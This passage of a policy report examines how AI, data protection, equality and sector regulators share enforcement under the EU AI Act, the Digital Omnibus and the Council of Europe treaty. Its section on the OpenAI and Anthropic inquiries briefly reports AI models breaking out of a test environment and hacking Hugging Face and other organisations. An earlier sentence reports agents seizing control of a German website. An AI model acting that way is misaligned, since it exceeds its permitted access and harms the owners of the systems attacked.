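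## Dividing the work with data protection, equality and sector regulators

Even an authority with enough staff will share many of its cases with other regulators, because one AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, can break several laws at once.

### One hiring tool, four authorities

In 2023 iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired English tutors online, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the commission, the group's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and turned away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant found out when she applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview.

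That software followed a simple rule, but a machine-learning tool could have a similar effect without using anyone's date of birth, because a graduation year or a long career also reveals a person's age. Suppose that in spring 2028 a European retail chain buys such a tool from a software company. A 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job at two in the morning and is rejected four minutes later. She suspects that the tool marks down older people, and at least four public bodies have a reason to investigate.

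| Body | Its question | What it can do | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority | Did the software company test the tool, and did the retailer use it properly? | Test the tool, order a correction or withdrawal, impose fines | Any power to compensate the bookkeeper |
| Data protection authority | Did the retailer use her data lawfully and explain the automated decision? | Demand files, stop the data use, impose fines | Jurisdiction over age discrimination as such |
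| Equality body | Did the tool put older applicants at a disadvantage without good reason? | Advise her, and in some countries decide the case or go to court | Engineers and the power to fine |
| Labour inspectorate | Does the retailer's recruitment comply with employment law? | Visit the retailer and question its recruiters | Powers that cover people who never got the job |

The four would need much of the same evidence, such as the tool's scores and the list of people who got an interview, but none of them can handle the whole case alone. The equality body may help the bookkeeper win compensation, but it usually can't take the tool off the market. The AI authority can, but that wouldn't give her compensation or a job.

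### Receiving the complaint

Someone who complains about a hiring tool shouldn't have to know which law it has broken. A single complaints desk can receive the complaint and forward it to the right authority, as Germany's central desk does when another market surveillance authority is responsible. For hiring tools, the desk would also have to forward complaints to the equality body, the data protection authority and the labour inspectorate.

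Complaints must be referred quickly because the time limits for discrimination claims are short. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to demand compensation from the employer, and in Ireland the usual limit for a claim is six months. Complaining to a regulator does not generally suspend these limits. If three offices each keep a German applicant's letter for a month before passing it on, she has lost her claim. The desk should therefore tell her about the time limit on the first day and give her the equality body's telephone number.

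The law should also treat the letter as reaching every responsible authority on the day the desk receives it. Otherwise the complainant could lose the rights that come with a formal complaint under data protection law. An authority that wants to pass the complaint on should first have to find another that accepts it.

### Choosing a lead authority

A *lead rule* determines in advance which authority runs an investigation. A list that names the lead authority for each use, such as hiring tools or credit scoring, works better than a general test. If the lead went to whichever authority opened a file first, the result would depend on where the complainant happened to write. Giving it to the authority whose law is "mainly" affected would let authorities keep arguing over who should lead. Luxembourg's Council of State objected to a bill that named a coordinator but had no lead rule.

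The lead authority needs to control the fact-finding but not the other authorities' legal conclusions. In the hiring case, the AI authority could obtain the tool and run the tests, while the equality body helped choose the comparisons. Suppose 600 applicants over 50 and 1,400 younger ones applied, and 30 of the older group (5 percent) and 210 of the younger group (15 percent) got an interview. That looks bad for the retailer, but the authorities still have to agree on whether the two groups had similar qualifications and how large a gap would count as evidence after accounting for any difference. If each authority runs its own test with its own age cut-off, the retailer can use the more favourable result to dispute the other.

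A joint investigation would also let the labour inspectorate question the recruiters during the same visit, and the retailer would get one list of demands instead of four. The list should name the legal power behind each demand, because a court may exclude evidence that an authority obtained for one purpose and used for another. Joint investigations take preparation, so they suit large cases. A phone call between the authorities is enough for most others.

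Some disputes over which regulator leads will remain. The law should let a named official, such as the head of the coordinating authority, settle them within ten working days.

### Sharing confidential files

When an AI authority investigates a retailer, its file may contain trade secrets, thousands of CVs and statements from employees. Officials may commit an offence if they share this material without legal permission, so they tend to withhold it. A law that merely encourages cooperation will not change this, because it does not give them that permission.

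*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires market surveillance authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights to exchange information when they need it to enforce the AI Act or the other EU laws they oversee. But a recital on very large online platforms expects authorities to use information from an AI Act case under the Digital Services Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. Requiring consent protects companies from a search for evidence of unrelated breaches, but in the hiring case it would also let the retailer decide whether the equality body sees the test results. A national law should therefore require authorities to share the information they need for enforcement, without asking for the company's consent.

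An authority that receives information from another should be under the same secrecy rules as the sender, and it should get only what it needs. To check for age discrimination, for example, an equality body needs applicants' ages, qualifications, scores and results, but rarely their names. Statements that an employee had to make under threat of a penalty need stricter limits, because another authority might use them to punish that employee.

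### Article 77 and the bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law obtain the documents the Act requires. The equality body could use this power to get the software company's test reports and see whether anyone had compared age groups. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system, and the authority must closely involve the equality body in the test.

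The Omnibus changed the article in July 2026.

| | Original article | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the body asks | Not specified, but it had to inform the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority, which gets the material from the company or user if necessary |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems listed by use, such as hiring tools | No longer only these |
| Material | Documentation | Information and documentation, in machine-readable form |
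| Speed | No rule | "Without undue delay" |
| Cooperation | No general mutual duty in the article | Both sides must cooperate closely and assist each other |

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) objected to the first change before the law was final. Its letter to the Irish government, *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), welcomed the wider range of systems but warned that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers who could delay or filter information. The European networks ENNHRI and Equinet made similar objections in a joint statement of 12 March 2026. The networks argued that the new route could conflict with a 2024 EU directive that guarantees equality bodies effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, included the statement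 in its submission to the Dutch Senate, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

The data protection authorities were less critical. The EU's data protection board and the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions supported a central contact point because they considered it more efficient. But they wanted the law to make clear that market surveillance authorities only pass requests on, as an administrative service, and that data protection authorities keep their independence and powers (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

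The final text partly addresses these objections. It leaves the bodies' other powers untouched, so a data protection authority can still demand the retailer's files directly under the GDPR. An equality body can also demand them directly if national law gives it that power. The change is worst for human rights institutions and ombudsmen that have no such power, since the original Article 77 was arguably their only way to get a company's documents directly. It is also awkward where the market surveillance authority belongs to the government. In Hungary, for example, a body investigating a ministry's AI system might have to ask another minister for the documents.

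A single route has some advantages. Ireland has nine Article 77 bodies, and IHREC warned that they might send duplicate requests or each wait for another to act. It proposed a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation. A market surveillance authority can also use its own enforcement powers to back a request that a company might otherwise ignore. The gateway is a problem only if it can hold up requests, which a national law can prevent by setting a deadline of, say, ten working days, banning filtering and giving a right to challenge refusals in court.

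Market surveillance authorities should also, in turn, share information with rights bodies without being asked. The AI Act requires them to inform the relevant bodies when they learn of a serious incident that breaches fundamental rights or find a risk to those rights. IHREC wanted to be told of serious incidents on the same or the next working day. It also suggested that authorities refer cases early, before deciding whether to open them. Early referral seems sensible, because an engineer may not see that a ranking tool that favours "recent graduates" may be discriminating by age.

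The rights bodies must know that a system exists before they can ask about it. The European Commission proposed ending registration for systems on the high-risk list whose providers claim an exemption. EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, a statement from digital rights groups, pointed out that by the Commission's estimate a company would save only about €100. The final law kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

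### Did the rights bodies get any money?

All 27 EU states have named their Article 77 bodies, but the AI Act's duty to provide adequate money and staff does not cover bodies that have only an Article 77 role. Two EU directives from 2024 require adequate resources for equality bodies, but not for ombudsmen or human rights institutions without an equality mandate.

The limited published evidence suggests that many bodies received the role without the resources to perform it. In December 2025, 13 months after the deadline for the lists, IHREC was still asking for stable funding to match its new functions. ENNHRI and Equinet also wanted the new duty to cooperate to take account of their members' resources. In Germany, no funding accompanied the budget committee's estimate for the federal data protection commissioner.

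A small amount of funding would help equality bodies examine AI files. If a body examined 20 files a year at 60 hours each, it would need 1,200 hours of staff time, which is less than one full-time post. Without that post, its caseworkers will have to divide their time between the AI files and their existing complaints.

### Deciding in the right order

The AI authority might conclude that the retailer used applicants' data unlawfully while the data protection authority is still investigating. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar situation in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts without their consent. It treated this as an abuse of market power, partly because it considered the practice a breach of the GDPR. The Court had to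 decide whether a competition authority could find a GDPR breach at all.

In its judgment of July 2023, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) reproduces in part, the Court held that it could, where it needs the finding to establish the abuse. But under the EU treaties it also has a duty of "sincere cooperation" with the data protection authorities:

- If a data protection authority has already decided on the same or similar terms of use, the competition authority cannot depart from that decision.
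- If it is unsure what the decision covers, or if a data protection authority is examining such terms, it must consult that authority and may have to wait.
- If nobody has examined the terms and it believes they breach the GDPR, it must still consult first.
- If the data protection authority raises no objection, or doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue.

The duty of sincere cooperation applies beyond competition law, so an AI authority that relies on the GDPR probably has to follow the same steps. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal European Papers, argues that the reasoning could extend to the European Commission. The Court has not yet applied it to AI supervision.

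The last step is the most useful for a national law because it prevents one authority from blocking another by staying silent. "Reasonable time" is vague, so a statute could replace it with 20 working days. The judgment is less helpful for equality bodies because it protects the decisions of data protection authorities, while many equality bodies can only issue opinions, which an AI authority might ignore. National law could require the AI authority to follow the opinion or publish its reasons for disagreeing.

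The authorities should test the hiring tool first. The equality body would then give its view on discrimination, and the AI authority would decide whether the software company must correct or withdraw the tool. The data protection authority need not wait if it is only deciding whether the bookkeeper got a proper explanation. If the tool is still rejecting hundreds of older people every week, an authority with the power to suspend it should do so while the others decide.

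### Two fines for the same conduct

EU law forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence, a principle known as *ne bis in idem*. In *bpost* (2022), a Belgian postal company faced fines from both the postal regulator and the competition authority over the same pricing system. The Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may still punish the same facts if their laws pursue different aims and clear rules make the double proceedings foreseeable. The authorities must also coordinate closely, act within a short time of each other and keep the total penalty proportionate.

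Suppose the data protection authority fines the retailer €1.5 million because no human checked the rejections. The AI authority investigates the same failure and considers €2 million appropriate for it. It should then impose at most €500,000 more. This limit doesn't apply to a fine on the software company for poor testing, which is a different breach by a different company.

The AI Act already requires authorities to take earlier fines into account. In platform cases, the Omnibus recital says they should do so for fines in final decisions. A fine under appeal is not final, so two authorities could both impose the full amount in the same year and leave the courts to resolve the overlap. They can avoid this by telling each other about planned fines before announcing them.

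### Common guidance

Contradictory advice can do harm before anyone complains. The Dutch data protection authority advises employers to delete applicants' data within four weeks of the end of a hiring procedure, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to keep the automatic logs of a high-risk hiring tool for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. A personnel manager who has read only the Dutch advice might delete the records that an applicant needs to prove her case.

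The two rules are compatible if the retailer deletes the CV and keeps a restricted log without names. But a manager is unlikely to work that out alone, so the two authorities should publish a one-page explanation.

Tests for bias raise a similar problem, because a company needs data about applicants' characteristics to find out whether its tool discriminates. In exceptional cases, the Omnibus now allows companies that use AI systems, as well as those that develop them, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose. Age does not legally count as sensitive data, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to it. Joint guidance should give examples of both kinds of data.

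### Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The three countries coordinate their regulators in very different ways.

| | Ireland | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | 15, and nine Article 77 bodies, with some overlap | Ten proposed | Four forum members |
| Coordinator | AI Office of Ireland | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum |
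| Basis | Act of July 2026 | Government proposal | Voluntary agreement |
| Results | A law, an office and separate guidance | Regular risk reports and advice on the new structure | Joint research, joint advice and cooperation in a few cases |

**Ireland** has opted for what an Irish Times (2026) editorial headline called "spreading the burden widely". Its parliament, the Oireachtas, passed the necessary law quickly. The first main debate was due on 24 June, according to the parliamentary library's *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The president signed the Act on 21 July, and the law firm Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) reports that parliament did not amend the bill.

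The AI Office of Ireland now exists. On 30 July, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced that Paul Byrne, previously at the Medical Council, would be its first chief executive and that it should be operational by 2 August (*AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*, 2026). The government appointed its chairwoman and board a few days later (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026).

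The Office is to be the contact point for the public, give the 15 authorities access to technical experts, help them share information and support joint investigations. These are the right tasks, but the department does not mention a power to assign a disputed case or overrule an authority. It also lists driving "AI innovation and adoption" among the Office's tasks, which gives the coordinator the same double mandate as many AI authorities. Matheson expects the government to make the Office a market surveillance authority too. It would then sometimes have to settle disputes in which it has a stake.

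The bookkeeper might be fairly well served in Ireland. Ireland's 15 authorities include the Workplace Relations Commission, which also inspects employers and hears discrimination claims from job applicants. It is the natural choice to lead oversight of a hiring tool, provided that the officials who investigate the tool do not also judge her claim.

Ireland's authorities have not yet begun to coordinate their advice on AI. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which sets out lessons from its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. The report has chapters on subjects including transparency, children and automated decisions, but none on discrimination. That is natural for a data protection authority, but a retailer that relied on it alone could overlook discrimination, which was the bookkeeper's main complaint. The AI Office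 could start by combining such advice with IHREC's.

**The Netherlands** proposes two coordinators, the data protection authority (AP) and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI). In joint advice from November 2024, they recommended that AP supervise most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list and that existing inspectorates keep supervising the products and sectors they know. The pairing combines expertise in rights and engineering, but the two coordinators can disagree, so the final law should specify which of them decides.

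Since 2023, before the law was ready, AP has had a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms and regularly publishes reports on AI risks. The government gave AP €1 million for this work in the first year, with a planned increase to €3.6 million by 2026. This makes AP one of the few rights bodies with a separate budget for AI.

The other Dutch authorities can do less for the bookkeeper. In March 2024 the Senate rejected a bill that would have let the labour inspectorate check whether employers' recruitment methods prevent discrimination. In February 2025 the human rights institute, which is also the equality body, found in a non-binding opinion that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by sex in selecting who saw job advertisements. The institute would now have to rely on another authority to issue an order based on such a finding. For Facebook, that would be the EU's AI Office,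 which supervises AI built into very large platforms. If a Dutch market surveillance authority asked the AI Office to act, it would have up to four months to say whether it would do so.

The United Kingdom has the longest experience. Its competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. The forum has no powers of its own and does not change what its members may do. The members have published joint research on algorithms, and in April 2024 they opened a one-year pilot advice service that let a company put a question to all four and get a single informal answer.

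Some of the members have also cooperated on enforcement. The competition regulator consulted the data protection regulator on Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, small files that track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. In 2022 the competition regulator accepted binding commitments from Google that took both competition and privacy into account. Separate investigations might have pushed Google in opposite directions, because removing the cookies could protect users but harm rival advertising companies.

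The forum is much more useful to the retailer than to the bookkeeper. It does not handle complaints from the public, and the equality commission is not a member. In November 2024 the data protection regulator published the results of its audits of AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, which concerns the equality commission as much as the data protection regulator. A country that copies the forum should include its equality body from the start.

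None of the three arrangements has yet proved able to handle a large AI discrimination case from complaint to order. The British forum shows that willing regulators can cooperate without a statute. Ireland's law should help when regulators are reluctant to cooperate, but only if the AI Office can make them act.

### Signs of failure

A coordinator can spot some problems in its own records. If an authority passes on a complaint that another has already passed on, the two have probably not agreed on who is responsible. If a case has no lead authority after ten working days, the person who settles disputes needs to choose one. If two authorities ask the same company for the same test report, or one learns about another's investigation from a newspaper, this suggests that they are not sharing information.

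Conflicting guidance is harder to find, because the people who notice it are usually outside the authorities. The coordinator could ask companies, trade unions and advice centres for examples once a year. A low number of Article 77 requests may mean that the rights bodies get what they need informally, or that they have nobody to read the files.

The coordinator could also test the system directly by sending the bookkeeper's complaint to each authority once a year under an invented name. It would then count the days until someone tells the complainant who is handling the case.

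## Cooperation between national authorities across borders

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Many of the people in the photographs live in Europe, where Clearview has no office. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities fined it more than €90 million in total. The Dutch authority, the last of the four to fine it, said the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct.

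All four authorities had the power to fine Clearview, but a regulator can't send inspectors or bailiffs to another country. With AI, the developer, the user and the person harmed are often in different places. PYMNTS (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had sent EU regulators an incident report after a group of its AI agents took control of a German website. OpenAI is in San Francisco, the damage was in Germany, and the report went to the European Commission in Brussels.

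In a small country, a company that dislikes an order can also threaten to leave, since it would lose little by giving up a market of two million people. It may have more lawyers than the authority has staff.

### What the Framework Convention offers

The Council of Europe's AI treaty will set up a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, with no fixed timetable for meetings. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the organisation's Secretary General convenes the Conference only if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, asks for a meeting. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so a single government could delay them.

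The Conference can discuss how well the treaty works, including the effects of declarations about the private sector, such as Ukraine's. It can also recommend how to interpret the treaty. Parties are not bound by these recommendations, but should take them into account in good faith. A recommendation on what "necessary powers" means in Article 26 would be especially useful. A PACE committee hoped that reporting, peer pressure and the Conference's interpretations would bring progress over time.

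Under Article 25, the parties are to share information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks found in research or in the private sector. Norway could use this to warn the United Kingdom about a discriminatory welfare model. But the article does not oblige a party to hand over a case file, inspect a company on another's behalf or enforce a foreign order. The Council of Europe's January 2023 draft was somewhat firmer, since it required states to exchange information "on a regular basis" about systems they considered risky, while the final text requires exchange only "as appropriate".

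National supervisory authorities have no seat of their own in the Conference. ENNHRI and Equinet had proposed replacing it with a "Committee of the Parties", whose members would have come from the national supervisory authorities or the governments, as under Convention 108+. The Committee would have had the power to monitor and report on parties' compliance, and a standing group of human rights bodies, AI researchers, developers and civil society would have advised it. The negotiators kept the Conference and did not give it an express power to monitor compliance.

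There was a good argument for the proposal, since regulators know which companies refuse to hand over documents, while diplomats mainly have to defend their government's record. But a regulator who represents the state would have to defend that record too, which is hard to reconcile with independence. The Conference could avoid this problem by granting regulators observer status in its rules of procedure. A government can also include its regulator in its delegation.

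EU countries may apply EU law among themselves instead of the treaty. An authority in Slovenia would therefore use the AI Act to cooperate with Austria, and the treaty to cooperate with the United Kingdom if the United Kingdom ratifies it.

### Mutual assistance and Article 81

The EU's cooperation rules are much more demanding. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires market surveillance authorities to help each other. The AI Board can only advise and coordinate, but it has a standing subgroup in which these authorities compare cases.

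If the Slovenian authority is investigating a hiring tool and cannot get the test reports from the developer in Vienna, it can ask the Austrian authority, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days and investigate if necessary. It can also ask Austria to take enforcement measures. Austria may refuse if the request lacks evidence or would substantially impair its own authority's work, and an understaffed authority could often refuse on the second ground. The process also requires each country to have an authority that can receive requests, and Austria had not named a market surveillance authority by June 2026.

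If the tool breaks the AI Act, Slovenia can start a procedure that may end with restrictions in all 27 countries:

1. The Slovenian authority orders the company to correct the tool. If the problem extends beyond Slovenia, it informs the Commission and the other countries, and the company must correct the tool throughout the EU.
2. If the company does not act in time, the authority restricts or withdraws the tool in Slovenia and notifies the others of this measure.
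3. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice.
4. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the tool as well.
5. If somebody objects, Article 81 applies. The Commission consults the authorities and the company, and decides within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it approves the measure, every country must restrict the tool. If it does not, Slovenia must withdraw the measure.

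This procedure gives a small authority real influence over a company based elsewhere. A country can also use it to protect its own developer by objecting, but must then convince the Commission.

### Which systems moved to the AI Office

National authorities no longer supervise the providers of some of the most widely used systems. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office's exclusive competence over these systems began to apply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Under the text published by the European Union, an official can find the responsible body by asking these questions in order:

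1. Is the case about a general-purpose model itself? The Commission alone is responsible, as it was under the original Act.
2. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? The AI Office is responsible, without exceptions. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act.
3. Did the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on? If not, the national authority is responsible.
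4. If so, does an exception apply? National authorities keep AI related to products with their own EU safety rules, AI in critical infrastructure, and AI for the administration of justice. They also keep certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide.
5. Is the case about the provider or the user? The AI Office supervises a user only if the user is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

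| Case | Who supervises |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a Slovenian start-up builds on an American company's model | National authority |
| A hiring tool from the model's own developer | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the employer |
| A medical device from the model's own developer | National authority |
| An assistant built into a very large social network | AI Office for the provider |

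The exceptions are easy to misread. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the exception for police and banks covers systems they *use*, but the regulation refers to systems they *provide*. If a police force buys an assistant from a model developer, the AI Office may therefore be responsible for the developer while a national authority supervises the police. The guide also omits the exception for critical infrastructure.

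Dividing supervision by provider and user splits some cases between two authorities. If a welfare agency buys a fraud-scoring tool from the developer of the underlying model, the AI Office examines the developer and the national authority examines the agency. Each will probably need the other's files. The national authority must assist the AI Office when the Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system. A national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about a general-purpose model that it cannot get itself, and the Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

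A national authority that wants the AI Office to act against a provider must send its request through its country's single point of contact. Marcelin noted that in March 2026 the Commission's list contained only eight of these contacts for 27 countries.

Another weakness is how reports of serious incidents are shared. Providers supervised by the AI Office report these incidents to the Office, which must forward the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The regulation does not expressly require the Office to inform the country where the harm occurred. If a provider based in Ireland reported that its hiring tool had rejected older applicants in Slovenia, the Irish authority would receive the information, but the Slovenian authority might not. The AI Board's subgroup could fix this by agreeing to share such reports with every affected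 country.

### The case for and against the transfer

The lawmakers justified the transfer by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision. The AI Office already examines the models, so it makes sense for its staff to also examine a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. The company then faces one set of demands, and a small country doesn't need its own specialists in the largest models.

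Delays in the member states strengthened this argument, because a government that needs more time to name an authority is in a weak position to insist on supervising the largest AI companies. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the governments' written positions from February. In it, Ireland wanted further consideration of a German suggestion to extend the deadline for setting up national supervision, or to pause before infringement proceedings.

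Governments also have good reasons to keep cases with their national authorities. A national authority knows the country's labour law and welfare system, and can talk to the people affected in their own language. In policing and the courts, central supervision would also let the Commission see into the work of the state. The Commission's original proposal made an exception only for regulated products, and negotiators later added the exceptions for critical infrastructure, justice, police and financial institutions. The main reason given in the final regulation is that some sectors have specialised supervisors.

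Another objection is that a company's technical choices now determine which authority supervises it. If a chatbot company replaces its own model with one licensed from a competitor, supervision of the chatbot moves from Brussels to a national authority, even though users may notice no difference.

### Is the AI Office independent?

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The EU treaties require the Commission to be completely independent of national governments, which protects the Office from pressure by a minister who wants to help a local company. This requirement does not protect the Office from the Commission's own political aims. The Commission writes AI policy, wants Europe to attract AI investment, and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. The independence requirement in Article 70 of the AI Act applies to national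 authorities, not to the Office.

The Commission already faces pressure. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the US barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted that law, from entering the country.

Defenders of keeping the AI Office inside the Commission usually argue that the Commission has enforced competition law for decades, often against large American companies, and that the Court of Justice can review its decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the Commission, also supervises the Commission's own AI systems. These are strong arguments against the suspicion that the Office will simply obey industry. They are weaker against delay, because a decision to wait until trade talks are over is much harder to challenge in court than a fine. A separate agency whose director has a protected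 term would be safer, although it would take years to set up.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first large cases concern general-purpose models, which the original AI Act already assigned to it. They are therefore a better test of whether the Commission acts, and with what speed and determination, than of the new division of work.

Before August 2026 the Commission could only ask AI companies to cooperate. According to The Decoder, OpenAI offered it access to a model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after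 rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

Two days later the Commission's enforcement powers began. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

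*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies' reading is plausible, but it would be odd if a test stayed exempt after it had damaged somebody else's computers, and a court may have to decide.

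The AI Office has obtained replies from two companies that few national authorities could have pressed as hard. But about five months after the first disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal case. This pace is reasonable for a new team handling a new legal question, though it is slow for owners of hacked systems.

### The lead authority in data protection

The EU already has one authority lead cross-border cases under the GDPR's one-stop shop. If a person in Austria complains about Facebook, the Austrian authority receives the complaint, but the Irish authority normally leads the investigation because Facebook's main EU office is in Ireland. This rule is also why the fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed over ChatGPT did not stand.

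The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority disagrees with an objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities decide by vote. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads a large share of the most important cases. Other authorities have criticised it for being slow and lenient, and the Board has overruled it several times:

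- In the WhatsApp case, Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for inadequate information to users. After the Board intervened, the fine in 2021 was €225 million.
- An activist group complained in May 2018 about the legal basis for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Ireland accepted the company's main argument, the Board rejected it, and the decisions came more than four and a half years after the complaints. The fines totalled €390 million.
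- In 2023 Ireland did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Board insisted, and the fine was €1.2 billion.

Ireland's defenders point out that the companies contest almost every step, and that a rushed decision may fail in court. The Irish authority has also imposed some of the largest fines in Europe. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, and no other authority objected to its draft decision. Still, the three disputes suggest that other countries' power to object changed the results considerably.

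Norway's experience is even more relevant to a small authority, because the regulator of a country of 5.5 million people forced a decision that the ordinary procedure had failed to produce. The GDPR lets any authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. In July 2023 the Norwegian data protection authority used this power to ban Meta from personalising advertising without valid consent, and in August it began fining the company one million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

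A new regulation should speed up the ordinary procedure from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases, and a simpler procedure will take 12 months. The lead authority must also send the other authorities a summary of the main issues early on, so that they can disagree before it writes a draft. The countries will use the same rules to decide which complaints are admissible. These deadlines would have helped in the Facebook case, but they are still long for AI, because a company may have replaced its model several times in 27 months.

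The AI Act has copied the concentration of cases but not all of the safeguards. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act, but they cannot formally object to its draft decisions or overrule it by vote. The Office only has to notify a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market. Its exclusive competence also seems to leave no room for an emergency measure like Norway's. The EU should let national authorities take such measures when the Office has not yet acted, for up to three months and only in their own territory.

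### What an authority outside the EU can do now

An authority in Switzerland, Uruguay or the United Kingdom can regulate local users of foreign AI systems before the Framework Convention enters into force. If a local welfare agency uses a foreign company's model, the authority may be unable to inspect the developer, but it can order the agency to stop using the model until the developer supplies the test reports. National law can also require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, as the AI Act does for providers of high-risk systems.

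To obtain evidence held abroad, a national authority needs an agreement with its foreign counterpart. The agreement should name a contact on each side, set a time limit for replies, and specify whether the recipient may use the material in court. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have a confidentiality arrangement. Where personal data are involved, many countries can already use the Council of Europe's original data protection convention of 1981, whose parties include Switzerland, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. It requires each party's designated authority to give another party's authority, on request, factual information about specific data processing on its territory.

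Regulators have also investigated companies together. The British and Australian data protection authorities jointly examined Clearview and then reached separate decisions under their own laws. In 2025 the British authority fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million after a joint investigation with Canada's privacy commissioner, who had no power to impose a fine. Investigating together saves both authorities work, but each still has only the powers its national law gives it.

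Networks of AI supervisors are still at an early stage. *Pathways on Capacity Building*, a report from an expert roundtable for AI supervisory authorities, includes a chapter by Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy on cooperation among these authorities. The government institutes that test advanced AI have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members include Canada, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU. The institutes compare test methods and have tested models together.

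Institutes that test AI models may have agreements with developers that don't allow them to pass their results to a foreign regulator. They can share the tests themselves more easily. A supervisor in Montevideo could ask an institute for its method of measuring bias in Spanish, then run the test on the version of the model that a Uruguayan agency uses.

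## How to tell whether the authority is working

A New York City law requires an independent auditor to test software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote for bias each year. Employers must publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's audit office called this enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The state auditors found 17 that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

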